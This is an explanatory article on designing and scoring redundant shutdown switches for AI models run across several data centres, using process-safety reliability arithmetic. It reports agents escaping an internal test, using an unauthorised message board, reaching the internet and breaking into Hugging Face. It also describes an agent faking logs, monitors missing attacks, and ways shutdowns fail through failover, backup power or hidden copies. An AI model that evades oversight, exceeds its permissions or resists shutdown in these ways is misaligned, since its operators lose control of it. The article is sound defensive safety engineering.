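# Emergency shutdown switches spread across sites and continents: how to design them and judge them

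## What a shutdown system with many switches consists of

An emergency shutdown system is equipment, separate from the ordinary controls, that quickly brings a running process to a safe condition when something goes wrong. A clothes dryer has a small one, a temperature switch that cuts the heat if the thermostat fails, and refineries, boilers and nuclear plants have much larger ones. Such a system can have switches in several places, so that the operator can still stop the process if a fire or a broken cable disables one of them. These systems are harder to design for AI models that run in data centres on several continents, because the equipment that has to stop is also in many places.

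Shutting down AI systems became a practical question in the middle of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shut-off the next day. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that plan and act on their own) had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A kill-switch bill followed in Congress two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. By November researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology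 (CSET) were explaining the term to policymakers. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down the processes it believes are "contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event". It groups kill switches with the safety instrumented systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous.

That comparison is valuable because plant engineers have long experience of counting how such systems fail, but it has limits. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, by Hall, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who considers a single big switch like a factory's still more an aspiration than a reality in AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI runs across many computers, so there is no single plug. Unlike a refinery,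 an AI agent may also be able to move. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown.

Much of the design problem remains even in an easier case. Take an invented operator that serves one model from six data centres, two on each of three continents, and has up to five sites from which somebody can order a stop. It knows where all six data centres are and controls them. Real authorities may not have these advantages. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could run one are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train one. The invented operator's task falls between two cases that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation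 described to Hall: a local cut-off, which he called "probably technically trivial", and a global one, which he considered almost impossible.

### From the alarm to the confirmed stop

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes a safety function in a chemical plant as having three parts: a sensor that detects the dangerous condition, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) that determines whether to act, and a final control element, often a valve, that acts. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives an example with three pressure gauges, one logic solver and two shut-off valves. When the pressure reaches 48 bar, at least two gauges must register it, the logic solver must work and at least one valve must close. The extra gauge and valve provide backup only within their own stages. Every stage must work, so a failure of the single logic solver can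 prevent the shutdown. A shutdown system that spans continents has the same structure, but with more stages that must all work.

A person or a monitor first has to notice the trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert about unusual use of credentials went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers, and that staff then began to stop the test runs. OpenAI says that its present monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made this claim after the incident and says it used hindsight to improve its monitor for this sort of behaviour, so the claim may make the monitoring look better than it is. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed half of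 them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A warning then needs a decision. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the board existed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the company's new procedures, monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, and staff must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the order to pause. For severe cases, OpenAI eventually wants a fully automatic shutdown.

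The trigger is the point from which a person or an automatic detector orders the stop. The order takes effect only when it reaches the equipment, which someone else may control. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of the mechanism, and note that this need not be the developer. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them. Inside one plant, transmission can be over a single cable. For the six data centres, the order has to travel over long-distance networks to six destinations, and each copy can fail to arrive independently of the others.

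At the far end, an actuator carries out the order. It might be a program that ends all running jobs or a breaker that cuts the power. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in order of escalation: revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, cutting the network and finally cutting the electricity grid. The last step may not be the most reliable, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they had lost their grid connection. An actuator can also act on the wrong component. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* summarises guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026, which says that ending an agent's own process may not be enough and that the operator may have to restrict its network access and break its link to the machines that run the model.

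All this is meant to bring the system to its safe state, the condition in which it should end up and stay. For a pipeline valve that is simply "closed", but for an AI system it takes more thought to define. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, gives two reasons why shutdown can be hard: an AI system may run in many places, and it may be doing something, such as driving, that another system has to take over when it stops. Actions already under way are another difficulty. Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make.

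Last, somebody has to confirm that the system has stopped. This stage is easy to leave out, but Feldgoise and colleagues include it among the questions that an order may have to address. A dashboard that shows no activity is poor evidence of a stop, because connected services may still be carrying out earlier instructions. The dashboard is even less reliable if the system can write to it. In one scenario from Colgan and colleagues, an agent feeds its operator falsified logs for weeks. The textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* calls for separate sensors for shutdown and for everyday control. By the same reasoning, an operator could confirm a stop from the data centre's electricity meter rather than the model's own status page. To know how long a stop takes, an operator needs to know both when the order arrived and when the last customer lost access. Anthropic published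 the first time for the government's order, 5:21 pm Eastern, but its statement doesn't give the second.

### What "redundant" can mean

People who ask for "redundant kill switches" may mean any of three arrangements, and the arithmetic is not the same for all three.

Extra triggers make a stop less likely to fail if any one of them can order it, and so do extra actuators if any one of them can carry it out. If the operator in the example has five trigger sites, a power cut at one leaves four. A single data centre can have several actuators, such as a command that ends the jobs, a switch that disconnects the network and a breaker on the power supply. It helps if they work on different principles. The pipeline in *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* has two shut-off valves in a row, one with an electric motor and one with a piston, so that a single cause is less likely to disable both.

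When a model runs in several data centres, a shutdown is complete only if all of them stop. Each added data centre helps the service carry on when another breaks down, but it is also one more place where the stop can fail. Suppose that the stop at any one data centre fails one time in a hundred, and that the failures are independent. With six data centres, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99^6, or about 94%, so roughly one shutdown order in seventeen leaves the model running somewhere. With two, it would be about one in fifty. The value of a partial stop depends on the danger. It might well slow down a runaway process that needs a lot of computing power, but it does little against an agent that can carry on from a single data centre.

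Real systems nest these arrangements, so counting the working switches isn't always enough to tell whether a shutdown will succeed. The same textbook chapter describes a pipeline that splits into two branches with two valves each. Two closed valves stop the flow only if they are in different branches, while any three are certain to stop it. The same problem arises if each of the six data centres has two actuators. Six working actuators out of twelve are enough if there is one in every data centre, but ten are not enough if the two failed ones are in the same data centre.

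### Missed stops and false stops

A shutdown system can fail in two opposite ways. In a missed stop, somebody orders a stop and it does not happen; engineers call this a failure on demand. In a false stop, the system stops when nobody with authority wanted it to; engineers call this a spurious trip. Industrial figures for failure on demand often cover the sensor as well, so they include cases where a gauge never registers the danger and nobody orders a stop. The electricity industry uses "dependability" for cutting the power when required and "security" for not cutting it needlessly, whereas in computing "security" means defence against attackers.

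A circuit with two switches shows why there is a tradeoff between failing to stop and stopping falsely. The model may run as long as current flows through the circuit to a relay at the data centre. When the current stops, the relay ends the jobs. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the refining industry, describes industrial circuits that work this way, where opening the circuit orders the stop and the dangerous fault is one that leaves it closed. The opposite fault, a switch that opens by itself, can cause a false stop.

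Two switches can be wired in series or in parallel. In series, opening either switch breaks the circuit, so the stop still works if one switch is stuck closed, but there are two switches that could open by accident instead of one. In parallel, the current can take either path, so both switches must open to break the circuit. A single accidental opening then has no effect, but a single stuck switch prevents the stop. Engineers call the series arrangement 1-out-of-2, because one of the two switches is enough for a stop, and the parallel arrangement 2-out-of-2. More generally, an M-out-of-N rule requires at least M of N switches to signal a stop.

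Ye makes the same point with two valves in a pipe and tells designers to draw two diagrams, one for stopping when asked and one for not stopping unasked. Both diagrams show the same hardware, but valves that back each other up in the first form a chain in the second. A designer who draws only the first will not see that adding a valve makes an unasked stop more likely.

In the running example each trigger has a 1% chance of a missed stop and causes 0.02 false stops a year, or one in fifty years. These numbers are illustrative and come from no real operator; they also cover the trigger alone, not the network or the actuators. They are at least of a size that engineers use in worked examples. One in PTQ assumes a device that develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and a test once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the device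 is dead at the moment of need is 0.02 × 0.5, which is 1%. The magazine's assumed rate for the harmless-looking failures that cause false stops is 0.01 a year, half the rate in the running example. With two triggers that fail independently, the example's figures become:

| Arrangement | Stop takes effect when | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | it orders the stop | 1 in 100 orders | 0.02 a year |
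| Two triggers, 1-out-of-2 | either orders the stop | 1 in 10,000 orders | 0.04 a year |
| Two triggers, 2-out-of-2 | both order the stop | about 1 in 50 orders | close to zero |

The bottom right entry is vague because it depends on how long a false signal lasts before somebody clears it. The 1 in 10,000 figure is suspect because it assumes that nothing can disable both triggers together, and two triggers on the same network or the same software will not achieve it. Larger groups of switches can do better than a single switch on both measures if formulas are used to choose a suitable voting rule.

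False stops can do harm. Ye explains that in industrial plants, frequent false trips make operators distrust the system, and they may bypass it; a bypassed switch will miss every stop. Each false trip also interrupts production and forces people to investigate and restart the process, which creates new chances for error. Stopping a served model affects its customers as well, because, as IT Brew notes, critical services that rely on it could go down too. Torres Echeverria, in a thesis on the design of industrial safety systems, treats failure on demand, false trips and lifetime cost as separate targets to balance against each other. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires the specification of each safety function to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips, but Ye says engineers often ignore this requirement. To follow it, the operator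 in the example would write down separate limits for missed stops and false stops before deciding how many switches to install.

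## Listing what must stop and setting the time limit

To judge whether a shutdown worked, an operator needs a list, written in advance, of everything that has to stop. This includes the six data centres, as well as the customer accounts, background jobs and stored credentials through which a model acts. Other companies may control some of these. For each item, the list needs to give where it is, who can stop it, and what observation would prove it has stopped.

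Feldgoise and colleagues offer a way to organise such a list. They sort kill switches into levels, from chips and buildings up to the software and communication links through which a model acts. Each level has its own intervention owners and its own narrow and broad actions. Narrow actions include blocking one network address or disconnecting one chip in a data centre, while broad actions include cutting the links between many addresses or disconnecting the entire building. Broad actions cause more disruption, so the right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, it may be enough to filter the criminal's address or restrict access to the API (the interface through which customers' programs reach the model). Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad actions, and then several owners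 have to cooperate.

For the invented operator, the inventory might begin like this:

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | What would show that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Model servers in the six data centres | The operator's staff, or a program at each site | The servers' power use falls to its idle level |
| Customers' access | The operator, at the gateway that receives requests | Test requests from every continent fail |
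| Agents already at work | The operator, or the customer who runs the agent's software | The agent's processes have ended and no instructions remain in a queue |
| Passwords, keys and accounts that agents hold | The service that issued each one | The service rejects them |
| Stored copies of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The operator and its storage provider | No machine can load a copy without fresh approval |
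| Spare capacity for emergencies | The operator or a cloud provider | An attempt to start the model there fails |

A stop can work for one item on the list and fail for another. Closing the gateway shuts out customers within seconds but does not stop an agent that is an hour into a task. The operator also has to choose whether jobs end immediately or first finish a step that would be dangerous to leave half done. Machinery standards formalise this choice as stop categories.

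The inventory is of little use in an emergency if responders can't pick out the right jobs from thousands of others. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a company-wide tool, still in development, that would find and halt evaluation runs (tests of a model) by type of workload, agent or task. Without labels for these types, responders have to search by hand or stop everything.

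Some entries will have no switch that the developer controls. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which modifies it and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the resulting agent. The developer should still list this copy, with the firm's emergency contact, so that nobody declares a shutdown complete while it is running.

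### Who acts when the first attempt fails

The inventory shows which stops an operator can carry out alone. Colgan and colleagues arrange the full range of stops as a six-rung ladder and give a reason each might fail. They define a "deployer" as a company that puts a model into use, whether or not it developed the model.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
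| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on equipment outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
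| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centres | It involves many private companies, any missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The invented operator controls its data centres, so it can use the first four rungs itself, and its emergency plan should not depend on the last two. Those matter more to a government dealing with a company that cannot or will not act. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and nobody can shut down the software. Even then, they call the grid "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a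 Rogue* (2026) reports that US law gives officials no quick way to order the cut.

A single cause can make several of the six rungs fail together. Suppose each rung fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all six would fail together once in a million emergencies. If an agent has taken over the administrator accounts behind the first three, those three fail together and the chance rises to one in a thousand. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause failures at every level, by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or by breaking into the computers that would carry it out.

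The best argument for keeping a power cut on the list, despite its weaknesses, is that energy controls and software controls fail for reasons that are only partly related, as *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests. An agent can copy a file, but it cannot move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts and needs land, cooling and transformers. The argument is weaker for smaller sites that can still serve a model.

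### Backup power

Engineers build data centres to keep running when the grid fails. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a large-scale example from northern Virginia in its *Incident Review*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid because the data centres' own protection systems switched to backup power, not because the utility's equipment disconnected them.

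PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, lists another event of about the same size on 17 February 2025. The largest it has experienced came on 22 July 2026. After a mechanical failure took a line out of service, data centres moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup generation in two waves. The first wave caused a voltage disturbance that set off the second.

NERC explains that batteries take over the moment the voltage drops and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Many sites return to the grid automatically within moments. Others count disturbances and, typically after three in one minute, stay on backup until staff reconnect them by hand. This was the main reason about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours in 2024.

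Nobody was trying to shut these data centres down, so the events show that the switch to backup power works but not how long a site could keep running after a deliberate power cut. That depends mostly on fuel. Gottlieb's blog post *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environment department, reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. If that is typical, a grid cut alone would leave an agent far more time than it needs.

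To stop a data centre by cutting its power, an operator therefore has to cut it between the backup equipment and the servers, which requires the cooperation of whoever runs the building. The operator also has to confirm the stop by measuring the power that reaches the servers, because the reading on a grid connection meter can fall to zero either when the servers stop or when they switch to diesel.

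Cutting off several large sites at once could also disturb the grid for other users. In July 2026 the PJM grid had large swings in voltage and frequency, and its operators needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. An authority that deliberately disconnected as much demand could at least warn the grid operator first.

### Failover

Large online services also use failover, which automatically transfers work to another site when a whole data centre goes down. A monitoring program typically sends each site a test message every few seconds. If a site leaves several unanswered, the program directs customers to the remaining sites, where a scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) can start more copies of the model to serve them. Unless engineers have provided for it, both programs respond to a deliberate shutdown in the same way as to a fire.

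Suppose each of the six data centres normally works at half its capacity and the operator stops them one at a time. After the first stop, the other five run at 60%. After the second, four run at 75%, and after the third, the last three run at 100%. Half the sites are off, yet the service still answers every request. The scheduler can also undo a stop within a single data centre. If it is set to run 200 copies of the model, it will replace each copy the operator ends, so the operator has to change that setting to zero before ending any jobs.

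One remedy is to order all the sites to stop at the same moment, so that no live site remains to take over the work. This works only if every order succeeds. At the failure rate assumed earlier, at least one order fails in about one attempt in seventeen, and failover then sends all the customers to any site still running. That site may collapse under the load, but operators should not count on this. The other remedy is to disable failover first, but this adds a step that can fail and leaves the service unprotected against an ordinary breakdown until the stop takes effect.

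The invented operator would do best to combine the two by first freezing the system, so that no scheduler can start or move a copy of the model, and then ordering all six sites to stop together. The freeze must also cover spare capacity at cloud providers. A freeze set off by a false alarm does little harm, because customers will hardly notice it unless demand jumps or a data centre fails in those minutes. An automatic detector could therefore impose the freeze at once, while people are still deciding whether to order the stop.

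### A time budget for the six data centres

The time limit should depend on how quickly harm could occur, not on how quickly the equipment can shut down. Process engineers start with the time between the first fault and the accident, and the whole safety function has to finish within it. Nobody knows that interval for AI agents in general, but the July incident provides one figure. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a chronology drawn from OpenAI's conference presentation, Willison (2026) reports that the agents went from their first foothold at Hugging Face to full control of several of its computer clusters in under 13 hours. To prevent something similar, an operator would have to complete the shutdown well within that time, preferably before an agent gained any foothold.

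The time limit must cover detection, decision, transmission, actuation and confirmation. Spreading the sites across continents adds only a fraction of a second of physical delay to transmission. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, and points on the Earth's surface are at most about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a signal taking the shortest route would arrive within about 0.1 seconds. Allowing a generous 30,000 kilometres for detours in real cables raises this to 0.15 seconds, or 0.3 seconds for an order and its acknowledgement.

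Messages can get lost, so the sender should repeat the order until each site acknowledges it. If it tries once a second and treats a site as unreachable after ten seconds, the budget for the invented operator could look like this:

| Stage | Allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | OpenAI's goal for notifying staff once a monitor has flagged something |
| Decision | 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit for showing that an alarm is false |
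| Transmission | 10 seconds | Fibre delay plus repeated attempts |
| Actuation | 2 minutes | Assumed time to end the jobs at all six sites |
| Confirmation | 5 minutes | Assumed time to check the power readings and send test requests |
| Total | about 67 minutes | |

Sixty of the 67 minutes pass before the order leaves the trigger. The decision takes 30 minutes, which is 12,000 times as long as a signal takes to travel 30,000 kilometres one way. Halving the decision time would save 15 minutes, while halving all three later stages would save less than four. Faster links between the continents are therefore a poor use of money. The operator would gain more by agreeing beforehand which alarms justify a stop and by keeping someone on duty with the authority to order one.

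The detection figure is more optimistic than it looks, because OpenAI's 30 minutes begin when a monitor flags the worrying activity rather than when the activity starts. No target can cover activity that the monitor never notices. The decision figure also has a gap, because the person who receives the alert may be asleep or out of reach. OpenAI pages its staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, and it is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded within a short time. That would limit how long the decision stage could last, but it would also stop an evaluation needlessly whenever a false alarm coincided with a broken pager.

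The operator should apply the time limit to the last of the six data centres to stop, not to the average. If five stop within a minute and staff have to drive to the sixth, the shutdown takes as long as the drive. The plan also needs to set when the operator stops repeating the order and tries another actuator. In this budget, that could be after ten seconds for a site that does not acknowledge the order and after two minutes for one that acknowledges it but keeps running.

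### How long detection took in July 2026

The response to the Hugging Face incident took far longer than this time limit. After an outage on a shared server, OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on 5 July at 19:50 UTC. They had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. Willison's chronology adds that OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials and patched the flaw. But agents remained active, and on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, they reached the internet again. If the inventory had listed the agents as a separate item, repairing the server would not have counted as a stop.

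The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the events between 26 June and 13 July for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face did not know at the time who owned the agents attacking it.

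OpenAI took about another week to find out. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. On 19 July OpenAI began to revoke the affected credentials. Willison recounts that the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the two investigations concerned the same incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

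By these dates, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to learn that its own agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and that realisation, and Tom's Hardware reports roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face. Each of these delays is more than a hundred times the 67 minutes in the budget. More switches would not have shortened the delay, because for most of that time nobody knew there was anything to stop.

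An operator can stop its agents before it has proof that they are responsible for an attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous AI agents. A company testing such agents could have a standing rule to pause its tests after news of this kind until it had ruled itself out as the source. In July, this rule would have brought the stop forward by three days, which would still have been too late to prevent the breach. The rule would also cause some unnecessary pauses, but pausing an internal test is much less disruptive than shutting down a service with customers.

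The incident also shows that an inventory can grow during an emergency. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Each platform had to reject the credentials before its part of the stop was complete. A list of OpenAI's own data centres would not have included these platforms.

### Copies outside the known data centres

Everything so far assumes that the operator can find the machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider shutdown fairly straightforward technically as long as the AI systems are confined to data centres. If a system has spread widely to personal computers, they are not sure that anyone could shut it down. Responders might trace some copies through their internet addresses, but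 according to the paper this could be very difficult or effectively impossible. The last resorts it lists for further research include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, either of which would harm many people who had nothing to do with the system.

Copies can also spread without a model escaping. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Those copies have no common owner, gateway or scheduler, and a stop at the six data centres would leave them running. Barnett and colleagues expect that preventing people from using a powerful model will be very hard once its weights are public. The same is true of stolen weights, so the security of stored copies limits what a shutdown system can achieve.

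The paper also grades how ready the relevant technology was in 2025. It found no technological hurdles to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or placing controls such as chip kill switches at data centres. The lowest grade, for measures that have no working prototype or whose important aspects are still undefined, went to chips that report their own location and models that run only on particular hardware. These two measures could help against missing chips and leaked weights. By these grades, which the paper calls preliminary, the technology for stopping known sites is much closer to ready than the technology for finding or disabling unknown ones.

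Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand, so that an AI system finds fewer weaknesses to attack. Shutdown switches can help only while regaining control is still possible. An operator that has published its weights, or suspects their theft, should list those copies in the inventory as ones it cannot stop, so that whoever orders a shutdown knows it will be partial.

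## Choosing how many switches to have and how many must agree

With two triggers, the operator of the six data centres can reduce either missed stops or false stops compared with a single trigger, but needs at least three to reduce both. The arithmetic still assumes that triggers fail independently, which is optimistic.

### Missed stops

Suppose three sites each have a trigger, and a shutdown requires a stop signal, which engineers call a vote, from at least two of them. In an emergency, staff at all three sites order the stop, and each trigger has a 1% chance of failing to deliver its vote. The stop fails if two or three votes are missing. Exactly two votes can be lost in three ways, each with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three are lost with probability 0.01³. The total probability of failure is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000.

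In general, an M-out-of-N stop fails when at least N − M + 1 triggers fail. If each trigger fails with probability p, the chance of a missed stop is given by the binomial formula:

P(missed stop) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed from k = N − M + 1 to k = N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k triggers out of N. When p is small, the first term of the sum is much larger than the rest, so the formula is approximately 2p for 2-out-of-2, 3p² for 2-out-of-3 and 10p³ for 3-out-of-5. The power of p is the number of triggers that must fail together to cause a missed stop. At 1% per trigger, raising that number by one makes a missed stop tens or hundreds of times less likely.

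### False stops

Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which one trigger produces false votes, 0.02 a year in the example. If one vote is enough for a stop, every false vote causes a false stop, so N triggers cause Nλ false stops a year.

Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, a false vote does nothing unless another arrives before somebody clears the first. Call the time that a false vote stands T. The three triggers together produce false votes at a rate of 3λ. While one of these votes stands, the other two triggers can produce another at a rate of 2λ, so the chance that one does so in time is about 2λT. Multiplying the two gives 6λ²T false stops a year. The same reasoning for any M and N gives:

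False stops a year ≈ N × C(N − 1, M − 1) × λ × (λT)^(M − 1)

The operator has a lot of control over T. If staff take a month to clear a false vote, the 2-out-of-3 rule gives 0.0002 false stops a year, or one every 5,000 years. If nobody checks until an annual test, a false vote stands for half a year on average, and the rate rises to one false stop about every 830 years. An alert that pages someone whenever a lone vote appears is therefore an easy way to reduce false stops.

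The table uses the example's figures and a T of one month.

| Rule | Chance of a missed stop | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | one in 50 years |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | one in 25 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.02 (1 in 50) | one in 15,000 years |
| 1-out-of-3 | 0.000001 (1 in a million) | one in 17 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0003 (1 in 3,400) | one in 5,000 years |
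| 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 (1 in 250,000) | one in 2,500 years |
| 2-out-of-5 | 0.00000005 (1 in 20 million) | one in 1,500 years |
| 3-out-of-5 | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | one in 600,000 years |

The largest of these numbers are not reliable forecasts. In an exercise from an industrial training text hosted by ibiblio, two shutdown valves each fail 1.5 times in 10,000. Multiplying gives a one in 44 million chance that both fail, but a maintenance error that affects both valves is surely more likely than that. The table is more useful as evidence that, beyond a handful of triggers, random faults in single triggers are no longer the main problem.

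The 1% also doesn't account for people failing to respond. If each vote depends on a duty officer who fails to respond in time 10% of the time, the chance of a missed stop rises to 2.8% under 2-out-of-3 and 19% under 2-out-of-2, but is still only 0.05% under 2-out-of-5. An operator that relies on human votes therefore has good reason to have more voters than the number who must agree.

Voting also lets the operator use more sensitive triggers. All About Circuits, an electronics education site, recommends wiring a fire alarm so that a broken wire sets it off instead of silently disabling a switch. Suppose a similar change to the triggers cuts missed votes to 0.1% but raises false votes to one every ten years per trigger. A single trigger would probably cause too many false stops. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the system would miss about 1 in 330,000 needed stops and make one false stop every 200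 years.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable relays

The idea of combining poor switches into a good one goes back to the 1950s. *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) recounts that John von Neumann studied how to build reliable computers from unreliable logic gates, while Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, in a 1956 paper, started from relays (electrically operated switches). *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes their idea as replacing one unreliable relay with a network of relays that all receive the same signal at the same time. If each relay is closed with probability p, independently of the others, the network conducts with probability h(p), called its reliability polynomial.

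A small case shows how this reduces both kinds of failure. Put two relays in series on one branch, two more on a second branch, and connect the branches in parallel. Current flows if both relays on at least one branch are closed, so

h(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

Suppose this network replaces the single relay in a circuit where the model runs only while current flows. Each relay has a 1% chance of sticking closed when it should open, and a 1% chance of being open when it should be closed. The probability of a missed stop, where the network conducts when it should not, is h(0.01), or about 0.0002, which is 50 times lower than with one relay. The probability of a false stop, where the network breaks the circuit when it should conduct, is 1 − h(0.99), or about 0.0004, which is 25 times lower than with one relay.

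The designer can then repeat this step by replacing each of the four relays with a copy of the whole network. With sixteen relays, the chance of a missed stop is about 1 in 12 million, and the chance of a false stop is about 1 in 1.6 million. According to *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*, Moore and Shannon proved that repeatedly composing a network with itself in this way makes it significantly more reliable.

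This works even with poor relays, but not with arbitrarily bad ones. For a 2-out-of-3 vote, the chance of a missed stop is 3p² − 2p³, which is lower than p only if p is below one half. If each trigger fails more often than it works, a vote among three is less reliable than a single trigger. Moore and Shannon also assume that the switches act simultaneously, which is easier to achieve with relays than with staff on three continents, who may receive the warning at different times and disagree about it.

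### How many is too many

If one vote is always enough to cause a shutdown, adding triggers eventually does more harm than good. Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan studied this kind of problem in 1963. Gen, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit them with finding the best number of redundant units for a system whose units can fail in two ways.

To see why there is a best number of triggers, suppose the operator has to order one genuine stop a year and a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. With N triggers and a 1-out-of-N rule, the expected harm per year, measured in false stops, is 1,000 × 0.01^N + 0.02N. This is 10.02 for one trigger, 0.14 for two, 0.061 for three and 0.080 for four, so three is best. The fourth trigger prevents almost no missed stops, because so few remain, but it adds as many false stops as the first did.

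Nobody knows the true ratio of harms for an AI incident, but the best number changes little with it. The best number is two if a missed stop is only 100 times as bad, and four if it is 100,000 times as bad.

An operator that can also change the voting rule does much better. With five triggers and the original ratio of 1,000, the expected harm is about 0.01 under 3-out-of-5, a simple majority, and 0.0007 under 2-out-of-5. 3-out-of-5 is better only if a missed stop is less than about 68 times as bad as a false one. That threshold rises to about 680 if genuine orders come once in ten years, because false stops then make up more of the total harm. On these figures, 2-out-of-5 is the better choice for a system that could cause serious damage. The main argument against it is that an attacker would need to take over only two sites to cause a shutdown.

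All these rules give each trigger an equal vote. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, which treats relay circuits and juries as the same mathematical problem, finds the conditions under which an M-out-of-N rule is optimal. Equal votes make most sense when the triggers are about equally good. If the third site in a 2-out-of-3 arrangement has nobody on duty one time in five, the chance of a missed stop rises from 0.03% to 0.4%. Staffing that site properly may then help more than adding a fourth.

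### Why process plants often use 2-out-of-3

Ye's example of a plant with three pressure gauges, at least two of which must register the danger, is a common arrangement in process safety. The main reason, shown in the table, is that 2-out-of-3 is the smallest arrangement that beats a single device on both missed and false stops. A plant that needs both protection and continuous production gets them by adding two gauges.

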